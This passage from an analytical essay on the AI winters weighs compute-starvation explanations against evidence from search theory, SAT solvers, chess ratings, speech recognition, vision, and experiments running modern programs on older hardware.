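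The share of articles about AI fell from the start of the 1987 winter to a low in 1995, and rose steeply from late 2009. By 2016 it was more than four times its 2009 level, according to HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same study. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, so journalists seem to have lost interest in AI during the second winter more than they turned against it. But there was some disappointment, as complaints that the field was making too little progress were more common in the earlier years.

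These results are consistent with Schank's view that hostile newspapers were not the main danger, but they are not enough to confirm it. The series covers only one newspaper. It begins about a year before the downturn, too late to show whether enthusiasm in the press had encouraged funders, and it does not include the first winter. The workers agreed only 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic. An article could be rated optimistic for praising a modest new product or for predicting a thinking machine, so the ratings do not measure the gap between expectations and results.

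### Whether these models explain too much

A model that can fit any boom and bust predicts very little. In the gap model, anyone who knows when a funder cut its support can choose a tolerance that gives the right year. Roman and Bertolotti chose their numbers to illustrate different patterns and did not estimate them from AI funding. They link the 1980s winter partly to research that stayed within a few firms and laboratories, with too little sharing between them. But in their full model, booms and busts appear when technologies influence each other too strongly, so a winter could follow from either too little diffusion or too much.

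Even if the model were correct, it also could not predict when a crash would happen, because two runs whose starting demand differs by only 0.01 soon diverge.

Even with invented numbers, the gap model shows that funding can fall while hardware and capability rise, which is arguably all that the puzzle of the AI winters requires. To explain a particular winter, researchers would have to take the promises, tolerances and review dates from documents written before it, and also study technologies that never crashed. In *Bubbles and crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019) look for the causes of bubbles in major innovations over 150 years, which at least makes them less likely to build a theory around one case.

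The gap model has a mixed record in AI. It fits the market for expert systems, where sales fell far short of the forecasts. It does much worse with ARPA's speech programme and DARPA's vehicle, because both had met their main performance targets by the time their funding ended. Defending the model by claiming that managers privately expected more than they had written down would make it almost impossible to refute. Competition for money within the agency is a simpler explanation for both cuts.

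The model also treats each cut as a response to recent results, but a cut may have much older causes. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) summarises the computer scientist James Hendler's argument that cuts to American government funding in the 1970s partly caused the 1980s winter.

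## Why exponentially faster computers can bring small gains in search

The gap model assumes that each halving of the price of computing adds a fixed number of points to a program's usefulness. This assumption has a mathematical basis for search programs, because the number of steps they can look ahead grows by only a fixed amount each year even when computers improve exponentially.

Search means trying sequences of steps until one leads to a solution. A chess program tries its own moves and the opponent's replies, a planning program tries series of actions, and a theorem prover tries chains of deductions. If there are *b* options at each step (the branching factor) and the program looks *d* steps ahead (the depth), a full search has to examine *b*^*d* sequences, because each option leads to *b* more.

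### How depth depends on computing power

If a computer can examine *C* sequences in the time available, it can search to the depth at which *b*^*d* equals *C*. Taking logarithms gives

*d* = log *C* ÷ log *b*.

If a search program has *b* options at each step, making the computer *k* times faster lets it search log *k* ÷ log *b* steps deeper in the same time, however deep it could already search. If speed doubles every two years, search depth increases by the same small amount every two years.

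A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so searching one half-move (one player's turn) further ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine by about 35. Moravec estimated that general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. That growth would extend a full search by about 3.2 half-moves (log 100,000 ÷ log 35), which is less than two moves for each side.

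Chess programs can examine fewer moves by using alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the decision. Suppose a program has found that move A keeps the game level. It then looks at move B and finds a reply that wins the program's queen. It can stop examining B, because the opponent could choose that reply. The program makes the same choice as it would after a full search.

Pruning saves the most work when the program examines the best moves first. In that ideal case, the number of final positions falls from *b*^*d* to about 2 × *b*^(*d*/2). For four half-moves of chess, it falls from 1,500,625 to 2,449. Halving the exponent also doubles the extra search depth gained from faster hardware.

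| Type of search | Steps gained from a 100,000-fold speed-up | Wait for one more step if speed doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, full search (*b* = 35) | 3.2 half-moves | 10.3 years |
| Chess, ideal alpha-beta pruning | 6.5 half-moves | 5.1 years |
| Planning with ten possible actions (*b* = 10) | 5 actions | 6.6 years |

Most AI researchers did not get even these gains, because compute per program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

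Searching deeper is also different from playing better. A chess program cannot search to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and estimates who is ahead. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, pointed out that this method had worked in many programs but that nobody had formally justified it. Only experiments can show how much deeper search improves a program's play.

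### Lighthill's argument

In the 1973 volume by Lighthill and colleagues, Lighthill wrote that one general cause of the field's disappointments was that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. He defined this explosion in terms of the size of a program's knowledge base, because the number of ways to combine facts grows explosively as people add more of them. Sutherland restated it as the number of alternatives raised to the power of the number of steps, or *b*^*d*.

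Lighthill's argument is more pessimistic than the chess calculation because adding knowledge to a program gives it more choices at each step, which makes it worse at reasoning unless something guides the search. Suppose a program can examine a trillion sequences. If it has 10 facts to choose from at each step, it can search 12 steps ahead. With 100 facts it can search only 6 steps ahead, and it would need a computer a trillion times faster to get back to 12.

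Lighthill therefore doubted that SHRDLU could grow into a general program. He wrote that a large computer had been just enough for a slow conversation about toy blocks, and that the combinatorial explosion would prevent the program from covering a much wider subject. He accepted that weak computers were one reason researchers kept to such small worlds. But if he was right about the explosion, faster computers would enlarge those worlds only slightly.

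The methods that worked relied on heuristics, which Lighthill defined as stored human knowledge about how to solve a type of problem. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs, and he gave most of the credit to the people who wrote the programs' rules for judging a position. The computer mainly contributed speed in looking a few moves ahead.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy answered that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted only that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. Needham gave two everyday examples of heuristics. One was to look for a letter from the research council in the file with the council's name on it. The other was to travel from Cambridge to Edinburgh by going to London first. Such rules don't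 always work, but they save a lot of searching.

McCarthy also thought Lighthill had misunderstood chess. Experiments had shown that choosing which moves to examine mattered more than judging the final positions. In *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), his notes for a televised debate with Lighthill, McCarthy wrote that chess programs lose "because they look at the wrong variations".

According to the depth formula, a computer that can examine 1.5 million positions can make a full search of four half-moves. If it considers only the five most promising moves at each turn, it can look almost nine half-moves ahead. A full search to that depth, without pruning, would need a computer about 29 million times faster. A 100,000-fold speed-up also adds more depth to the selective search, 7.2 half-moves when *b* is 5 compared with 3.2 when *b* is 35. However, the selective program will sometimes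 discard the best move.

Michie called the combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of AI researchers and gave examples of programs using knowledge to overcome it. DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structures of chemicals, had to identify an ether whose formula allowed 11,428,365 structures. It used its stored knowledge of chemistry and a mass spectrum to narrow these to 22,366, and a second laboratory measurement narrowed them to one. The total reduction was far larger than the growth in computing power over thirty years, although some of it came from better data rather than the program.

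Michie's other example was a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. The problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying every arrangement quickly becomes hopeless as the board grows. But no arrangement can work, because every domino covers one black square and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour. This reasoning takes the same few steps on any board with an even number of squares on each side.

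But a person had to notice the colours, and Michie conceded that nobody had yet written a program that could invent such a way of looking at a problem. Sutherland also saw no prospect yet of programs creating their own heuristics. Lighthill was therefore right about an important limit of the programs of 1973. His claim that the intelligence came from the programmer was weaker, because Arthur Samuel's draughts program had learned to play far better than Samuel, partly by storing and reusing the results of earlier calculations.

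McCarthy underestimated search. He wrote that to play master-level chess, programs would have to recognise patterns of play as well as search trees better. Yet in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. The standard of the best human players was nearly fixed, so even linear growth in search depth was eventually enough for programs to match it.

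### What NP-completeness implies

In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook gave the combinatorial explosion a more precise mathematical basis by showing that the satisfiability problem, or SAT, is NP-complete. Leonid Levin reached the same result independently. SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. For example, choosing A true and B false satisfies "A or B, but not both".

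A computer can check a proposed answer to a SAT problem quickly, but *n* variables have 2^*n* possible answers. Here "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for SAT would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

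Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that AI's test problems turned out to be difficult in a fundamental mathematical sense, which dashed hopes of ingenious breakthroughs. He quotes the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge as saying that the key problems in planning, learning and reasoning all seemed to be NP-complete or worse.

But NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It gives good reason to doubt that any program can solve every SAT problem quickly, but it doesn't show how hard the problems are that people want to solve. In an editorial for Communications of the ACM (2014), Moshe Vardi wrote that worst-case analysis helps very little in understanding real problems. Theorists had proved that existing SAT programs need exponential time for some families of formulas, but engineers kept using them anyway.

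NP-completeness also concerns exact answers. A delivery company may accept a route slightly longer than the shortest one, and a program can often find such a route quickly. For some NP-complete problems, however, finding an approximation that is guaranteed to be good is as hard as finding the exact answer.

People face the same mathematical limits. A person planning a journey or proving a theorem has no method that is fast in every case, so an AI program would not need one to match human performance.

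### Better software and faster hardware in SAT

A program that tries every combination of true and false gains very little from faster hardware, because a 100,000-fold speed-up lets it handle fewer than 17 more variables in the same time. Yet Vardi reported in an editorial that engineers routinely solved industrial problems with millions of variables. He admitted that nobody understood why their programs' heuristics worked so well.

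*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakthrough in method around 2000. Earlier programs guessed a value for one variable, worked out the consequences, and returned to their latest guess when they reached a contradiction. They could run into the same contradiction many times in different parts of the search. GRASP, first written in the 1990s, instead worked out which guesses had caused the contradiction and added a rule against repeating that combination. With this method, called clause learning, one dead end could rule out many others that the program had not yet reached. Chaff, released in 2001, made clause learning much more efficient on large problems.

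To separate the effects of software and hardware, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three programs from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. They gave each program 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number of problems the programs solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer | Gain from hardware |
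|---|---|---|---|
| Old programs | 53 | 80 | 27 |
| New programs | 94 | 191 | 97 |
| Gain from software | 41 | 111 | |

Better software alone solved 41 more problems and faster hardware alone solved 27 more, but the two together solved 138 more. As in the chess example, a faster computer helped more when the program searched better. Part of the extra gain from combining them may come from programmers tuning their software for modern computers.

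The same experiment included programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had implemented the old and new methods in a uniform style. His basic program without clause learning solved 6 problems on the 1999 computer and 4 on the 2019 one, so it gained nothing from twenty years of hardware progress. His clause-learning program solved 31 on the older computer and 98 on the newer one. However, simplifying the problems beforehand raised the older method's score on the 2019 computer to 45, so clause learning was not the only way to benefit from faster hardware.

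The experiment does not fully support the claim by Fichte and colleagues, in their 2023 article, that algorithmic progress dominates. The new programs on the old computer solved 124 problems, as many as the old programs on the new one, if a problem counts as solved when at least one program in the group solved it. The test may also favour the new programs, because developers had often tuned their software on these problems.

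The results do not show that modern SAT programs would have worked during the first winter, because Fichte and colleagues allowed each program 512 megabytes of memory, more than 400 times as much as a fully equipped PDP-10 had. Clause learning needs a lot of memory to store its new rules, so a researcher who thought of it in 1974 might have been unable to use it on large problems.

### Implications for the compute-starvation account

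Search makes it less plausible that AI downturns follow slowdowns in hardware, because large differences in hardware growth produce small differences in search depth. With ideal alpha-beta pruning, Nordhaus's rates of hardware growth would have let a chess program search about 2.0 half-moves deeper over 1965–1975, 1.2 over 1975–1985 and 4.2 over 1985–1995. The gain in 1975–1985, when hardware improved most slowly, would have been less than one half-move smaller than in the decade before, and the largest gain would have come during the second winter.

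The depth formula fits better with the view that computers were too weak throughout, because it shows how a shortage of computing power could last for decades even if researchers always had the latest machines. A planning program that has ten options at each step and needs to search ten steps deeper would require a computer ten billion times faster. If computer speed doubled every two years, that would take 66 years. A better method could make up the difference much sooner, as McCarthy argued.

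The SAT results give some support to both McCarthy and Moravec. On average, new programs on the 1999 computer solved more problems than old programs on the 2019 computer, but only half as many as the new programs solved on the 2019 computer. Even McCarthy wrote in his debate notes that British AI groups were doing well "considering their weak computer resources".

The combinatorial explosion is also less relevant to vision, Moravec's main example. In his estimate, each image takes a fixed amount of work, so a computer ten times faster can process ten times as many images in the same time. Lighthill's argument is no reason to expect small gains from faster hardware on such tasks.

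A search problem can have a threshold, a depth that a program must reach to solve it. If a puzzle takes 12 steps to solve, a program that can look only 11 steps ahead may make no progress. But different problems need different depths, so steady improvements in hardware should let a program solve a few more of them each year. Thresholds can explain a sudden recovery of the whole field only if something else makes many tasks possible at about the same time, such as a method that works only with a certain amount of memory or data.

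## Performance over decades in chess, speech and vision

If faster hardware improves a search program in small, regular steps, its measured performance should keep rising even when funders lose interest. Chess is a good test of this because programs have been rated on the same scale as people since 1967. Chess programmers also escaped the 1-MIPS stall. According to Moravec, IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel were among the companies that lent their best machines to computer chess, because a winning program brought millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. Speech and vision researchers had no such sponsors, and the records of their progress are patchier.

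### Chess ratings from 1957 to 1997

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. A player rated *x* points above an opponent should on average score this share of the points, counting a draw as half:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*x*/400)).

A 200-point advantage gives a player an expected score of just under 76%, and a 400-point advantage gives about 91%. Players who do better than the formula predicts gain points, and those who do worse lose them. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that players informally call anyone above 2200 a master, that a grandmaster needs 2500, and that the world champion Garry Kasparov reached 2851 at his peak. An average tournament player is rated about 1500.

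The first and last ratings in the table are Moravec's. Those for Chess 4.x, Belle and Deep Thought come from *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990), by Deep Thought's builders, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues.

| Year | Program | Computer | Rating | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | IBM 704 | about 800 | – |
| 1967 | MacHack VI | PDP-6 | 1400–1523 | about 10 |
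| 1979 | Chess 4.x | Control Data Cyber | 2000 | – |
| 1983 | Belle | special-purpose machine | 2200 | – |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | workstation with custom chips | 2552 | 750,000 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | IBM parallel computer with 480 chess chips | over 2700 | 126 million |

Sources differ on the rating of MacHack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, wrote for an ordinary AI laboratory computer. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives 1400, but Greenblatt recalled an official rating of 1523. The figure for the program's speed comes from *MacHack Attack*, an online history.

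Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of its 1997 match against Kasparov, its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), report in *Deep Blue*. It came close to the usually quoted 200 million in quiet positions and peaked at 330 million. Moravec estimated that an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, which makes Deep Blue's average speed equivalent to about 2 million MIPS, while most AI programs of the time ran at a few hundred MIPS or less.

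### The ratings during the two winters

Chess programs gained between 40 and 72 rating points a year in each interval up to 1990. Progress did pause, but before the first winter. In an article for ChessBase, Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the chess program Phoenix, puts the level in 1970 at a rating of roughly 1400, no better than MacHack three years earlier. Programs then improved by 67 points a year to reach a rating of 2000 in 1979. That was about as fast as in any interval in the series, and it spanned most of the first winter, from 1974 to 1980.

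David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Until 1977 he thought no program was good enough to be worth a formal challenge. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7 by 4½ points to 1½. But the program won one game, which *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, records as the first win by a computer over a master.

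Better machines and better software both improved chess programs. The Northwestern University students who wrote Chess 4.x ran it on Control Data's large computers, and Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* notes that one of the company's hardware consultants joined their team. They also adopted iterative deepening, in which a program searches one half-move ahead, then two, then three, and uses each result to decide which moves to examine first in the next search. Monroe Newborn, who helped organise the early computer tournaments, credited iterative deepening with raising programs from good club standard to almost master level in a year or two. Judging by the ratings, the climb was probably slower, but Newborn was there and may be right that much of it came from software.

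Progress also continued after 1987. In November 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon had built it without official sponsorship. Their first machine, ChipTest, used parts worth no more than about $1,000, and they had roughly $5,000 to start work on Deep Thought. They could build the machines for so little because DARPA paid for a service that manufactured chips for universities. A single chip designed by Feng-hsiung Hsu generated moves ten times as fast as the 64 chips in Hitech, a leading chess machine of 1985. In this case better hardware reached AI researchers directly, at little cost, during the years when DARPA was cutting its AI budget.

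Cheap machines also improved. Ken Thompson (1990), the Bell Laboratories engineer who created Belle with Joe Condon, wrote that only the best computers played at master level in the early 1980s, but that by 1990 people could buy a master-level machine in a shop. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the best program on a Swedish rating list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It describes progress as very regular, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal gains. The list is better evidence than the handful of ratings in the table because it covers all of the second winter and is based on thousands of games.

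The table suggests slower progress in the 1990s, but Deep Blue's rating is uncertain. It beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, after an earlier version had lost 4–2 in 1996. Together the two versions scored 5½ out of 12, so Deep Blue's rating could have been close to Kasparov's, or a hundred points higher or lower. If it was as good as Kasparov at his peak, programs gained about 43 points a year between 1990 and 1997, only slightly less than before.

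### What a deeper search was worth

In 1982 Ken Thompson measured how much better a chess program plays when it searches deeper. He had Belle play against copies of itself that searched one half-move further ahead. Over 100 games, with depths from three to eight half-moves, each extra half-move added an average of 246 rating points. He and Condon then ran 300 games between versions searching four to nine half-moves and found an average gain of 217 points. Later experiments with other programs found gains of between 195 and 232 points.

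Chess programmers had already noticed in the 1970s that programs played better when they searched deeper. Hsu and colleagues describe two camps, one trying to imitate human reasoning and the other willing to use whatever worked on a machine. Once it became clear that ratings rose almost in line with search depth, the second camp became dominant and programmers rushed to get faster computers.

Thompson's figures are uncertain because each match had only 20 games. A program that scores 15 out of 20 appears to be about 190 points stronger, but its true advantage could be anywhere from about 40 to 480 points. Heinz (2000) calculated in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that at least 1,000 games per match were needed to tell whether the gains shrink with depth. He ran 17,150 games with the commercial program Fritz 6, at depths of five to twelve half-moves, and found that the gains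 do shrink. As both sides searched deeper, the version that looked one half-move further ahead won fewer games and drew more.

Shrinking gains from added speed may explain why a 1990 forecast about computer chess was wrong. Hsu and colleagues expected a successor to Deep Thought to examine a billion positions a second and play at a rating of about 3400, perhaps as soon as 1992. Kasparov granted that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" Deep Blue averaged 168 times the speed of Deep Thought. By the relation between speed and rating behind the forecast, that should have raised its rating to more than 3100, enough to score about five points out of six against Kasparov, but it scored three and a half. A six-game match proves little, and Kasparov may have been good at exploiting a machine's weaknesses, but the result suggests that added speed improved play less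 at the top level than it had at lower levels.

### Computing power and performance in five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked for the same relation in several fields. (Neil Thompson, an economist of computing at MIT, is not the Thompson who built Belle.) Among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, they found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points. The self-play experiments imply a similar number. With alpha-beta pruning, each extra half-move takes about six times as much computing, so if a half-move is worth 200 points, a tenfold increase is worth about 257.

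Computing power in chess grew by 38% a year. At 242 rating points for each tenfold increase, this growth accounts for about 34 of the 38 points that programs gained in an average year.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation in performance that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
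| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In all five fields, performance rose by roughly equal steps each time computing power multiplied by the same factor, as the gap model assumed. Weather forecasting is a useful comparison with AI because the American weather service kept buying larger computers. Its computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

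The percentages make computing power look more decisive than the evidence allows. Any two things that both rise for sixty years will be closely correlated, and software also improved over that period. Neil Thompson and colleagues therefore compared changes from one observation to the next as well. For chess, the gain from ten times the computing power fell to 93 points, and computing power explained only 3% of the variation. This is a harsh test, since programmers may need years to make good use of a new machine. The protein result depends on just five programs, and the oil result on one company, after the researchers dropped three others because their data were too few or implausible. Their stronger argument is that engineers in these fields run direct tests, such as giving a weather model twice as long to finish, and pay for bigger machines when the forecasts improve.

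### Speech recognition after 1976

Speech recognition has no performance series comparable to the one for chess. ARPA's programme ended in 1976, and regular public evaluations began only in 1988, after DARPA had resumed funding speech research. Nobody can plot progress through the late 1970s and early 1980s on a common scale, partly because the agency had stopped setting targets.

From 1988 the evaluations used the word error rate, the share of words that a program gets wrong. These rates also do not form one continuous series, because the organisers moved to a harder task when programs became good at the current one. They started with people reading aloud from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, then 5,000 and 20,000, and went on to news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Errors fell on each task and jumped when the next began, so vocabulary size is easier to follow over time.

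| Date | System | Vocabulary | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Harpy | 1,011 words | those who had supplied samples |
| 1987 | Sphinx | about 1,000 words | anyone |
| 1992 | Sphinx II | several thousand words | anyone |
| Late 1990s | Dictation programs for personal computers | effectively unlimited | mainly one regular user |

Sphinx II ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with special signal-processing circuits equivalent to another 100 MIPS. In 1971, 21 years earlier, ARPA's planners had assumed that a 1,000-word system would need about this much computing power. Harpy, however, had needed only a tenth of what they assumed. Sphinx II used most of its additional power to recognise more words from more people.

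The method had also changed. Sphinx and Sphinx II used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of states that the program cannot observe, such as the beginning, middle and end of a vowel. Each state has a probability of producing a given sound and a probability of leading to each next state. About a hundred times a second, the program measures the strength of the sound at different frequencies. It then looks for the words whose states would most probably have produced those measurements. A second set of probabilities describes which words tend to follow one another, so the program can choose between "two" and "too", which sound the same.

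The program learns the probabilities from recordings. It starts with a guess, uses it to estimate which state produced each moment of sound, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats. Nobody has to mark where each sound begins and ends, but researchers need many recordings. Carnegie Mellon collected hundreds of hours of speech by offering thousands of volunteers pizza and ice cream. Public bodies later distributed shared collections, which also let laboratories compare results on the same recordings.

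In the early 1970s, researchers thought that using grammar and meaning to recognise speech might require breakthroughs in AI. Huang and colleagues write that many linguists and AI experts doubted that anything as simple as a Markov model could represent such knowledge. Markov models worked well enough, and they consider statistical learning, together with the computers and data to support it, the main force behind later progress. But Carnegie Mellon's Dragon had already used such a model in 1974, so the idea was available throughout the first winter but lacked data, refinements and computing power. This fits Moravec's view better than Harpy's success on a slow machine did.

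James Baker, who built Dragon, later founded a company to make the best recogniser that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. He took 15 years to reach Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a program for dictating continuous speech. Huang and colleagues, who include Baker, say the company succeeded mainly by simplifying algorithms to get more from limited hardware, rather than by inventing more accurate ones.

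### Moravec's ladder of visual tasks

For vision, Moravec offers a list of what programs could do in real time at each speed.

| Speed | Task | Evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot against a mottled background | thirty years of vision research |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complicated grey patches | smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles |
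| 1,000 MIPS | Perceive surroundings roughly in three dimensions | several programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The last entry is converted from a slow demonstration. An hour at 10 MIPS is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS computer would finish in 3.6 seconds. So by 1998 Moravec had the kind of slow demonstration McCarthy asked for in 1976.

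The Stanford Cart shows both the value and the limits of such conversions. It needed about ten minutes of computing at roughly 1 MIPS for each metre it travelled. At 1,000 MIPS the same computing would take 0.6 seconds, so the Cart could have moved at a brisk walking pace. But it lost track of its position about every twenty metres, so a faster Cart running the same program would have been lost after about twelve seconds.

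Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing allows a rough check of the 100-MIPS entry. It describes a Navlab car that followed roads under the control of an ordinary notebook computer. If the notebook was about as fast as the personal computers of 1994, it ran at around 30 MIPS, so 100 MIPS looks about right for following a road, or a little high. The check is only partly independent, because the speed for 1994 computers also comes from Moravec.

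The ladder has no dates or error rates, so it doesn't show how quickly vision improved. Moravec also added tasks after programs had succeeded at them, and left out programs that failed at the same computing speed. DARPA's vehicle, for example, went astray on shadows and shiny pebbles for reasons that had little to do with its processor. Combined with the 1-MIPS stall, the ladder implies that vision programs in ordinary laboratories stayed near the bottom until the late 1980s and then advanced quickly. If so, they made little progress during the first winter or the boom of the early 1980s, and started to improve during the second winter.

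### Why these fields may not represent AI

Chess, speech and vision are a biased sample. Moravec chose examples that supported his argument, and Neil Thompson and colleagues chose fields whose practitioners were already buying as much computing power as they could afford. Chess has fixed rules, complete information and an undisputed winner, so a faster program can search more moves ahead without learning anything new about the world. Running a thousand times faster may not help a program that misunderstands a story because it does not know that people carry umbrellas to stay dry.

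Between 1960 and 1990, nobody kept a measure comparable to chess ratings for common-sense reasoning or understanding ordinary language. Those problems were closer to what many AI researchers had promised to solve, and funders may have seen little progress on them while chess ratings climbed. The chess record is therefore not evidence that funders were wrong to be disappointed. It is also not evidence that a supercomputer would have helped a program that reasoned about everyday life, since hardly anyone had a supercomputer to try.

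Chess programs ran on increasingly fast computers, and their ratings rose fairly smoothly through both winters, while funding for the rest of AI did not. This supports Moravec's claim that the stall held back programs of that kind. Speech fits this pattern less well because DARPA increased its speech budget during the second winter, so funding and measured performance rose together. In vision, neither the standstill nor the later advance matched changes in funding. None of these records shows performance falling or levelling off just before funders made their cuts in the mid-1970s or the late 1980s.

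## Experiments with modern programs on old computers

Running a modern program on an old computer, or on a new one slowed to the same speed, lets researchers separate the effects of better programs from those of faster computers, which they cannot fully do from performance records. The SAT tests used this method. Such experiments come closest to testing McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for anyone who knew how to program them.

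### Stockfish on slower computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke (2020) asked how slow a computer could be and still play chess as well as Garry Kasparov did in 1997. Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, played 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. To simulate slower computers, hippke limited the number of positions a version could examine, then used old speed tests to convert those limits into MIPS and dates.

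Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 with only 68 MIPS. The Intel 486 of 1994, a desktop processor, ran at about 70 MIPS, so by this estimate a home computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him. The gap between Stockfish and the best programs of the time was at most a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The gap was smaller on computers of the late 1980s, because no program can do much on a very slow machine.

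A comparison with Deep Blue gives a much larger factor if its chess chips are counted. Those chips only processed chess moves, and Moravec estimated that an ordinary computer would need 3 million MIPS to imitate them, about 44,000 times what Stockfish needed. Deep Blue's general-purpose power was only about 1,000 MIPS, or 15 times what Stockfish needed.

Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, the usual time for a tournament move. Stockfish ignores most possible moves and needs fewer than 100,000 positions to play at Kasparov's level. Desktop programs of the 1990s had no special chips, so they had to be selective too, which makes Stockfish's advantage over them smaller. Its larger advantage over Deep Blue shows how much computing a good choice of moves can save, as McCarthy had argued in 1973, but overstates how far software in general has improved.

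### How much each doubling of speed was worth

In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke repeatedly halved Stockfish's thinking time and measured the loss in strength. The table shows some of the results.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
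| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The losses vary from one step to the next, but doubling the speed clearly helps a slow computer far more than a fast one. Matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so Stockfish may play better on slow machines than the table suggests.

The follow-up moved the date when a home computer could have played at Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. The new date looks cautious. By interpolation, Stockfish needs to examine about 83,000 positions per move to reach a rating of 2850. A 1989 desktop computer with an Intel 386 processor could examine about 1,000 positions a second, so it would take 83 seconds. A 1995 Pentium would take 13 seconds, and both times are well within a three-minute move. However, hippke had to adapt the program to run on such old processors,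 and the ratings come from games between computers, which may not match human ratings exactly.

Extending the estimate to 1 MIPS, the usual speed of computers in AI laboratories until 1990, is riskier. By Moravec's figure of 16,000 instructions per position, such a computer would examine about 11,000 positions in three minutes. This corresponds to a rating of around 2300, which is master level and far above MacHack's in 1967. But programmers would first have had to make Stockfish fit in the computer's memory. It normally reserves 128 megabytes for storing positions, about a hundred times the full memory of a PDP-10. Memory size makes little difference to Stockfish's strength on modern computers, but hippke kept it constant in the 2020 experiment, so the results do not show how well the program would play with almost no memory.

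### Old programs on new computers

The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that comparing old and new programs on hardware from only one era can be misleading, because programmers write for the computers they have. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021), he proposed two measurements and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version. One is the least computing power a new program needs to beat an old program running on the old program's original hardware. The other is the computing power an old program needs to beat a new one running on modern hardware. The second figure should be larger, because it also includes the new program's adaptation to faster machines.

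*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) describes an attempt at the second measurement. Rebel 6, from a series that had won a world computer championship in 1992, ran on a modern computer and lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. Faster hardware was therefore not enough to make the old program competitive, but the result gives no estimate of the gap, because a program that loses every game could be 1,000 or 2,000 rating points weaker.

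A more informative experiment compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one, while good desktop processors had become about 8 times faster. Giving the older version 8 times as much computation closed between 30% and 50% of the gap, depending on how hippke measured it, so software accounted for at least half of the improvement. The result covers only eight recent years and very fast games, and the newer version uses a small neural network that its developers trained on modern computers.

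The SAT tests also show that the best program on one computer may not be the best on another. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three modern programs on the 1999 one. It solved 77 problems there, only four more than Grasp, a program from 1996. Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern machines contributed. Such experiments may therefore underestimate what today's programmers could achieve on old hardware by writing for it from the start.

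### A transformer on a PDP-11

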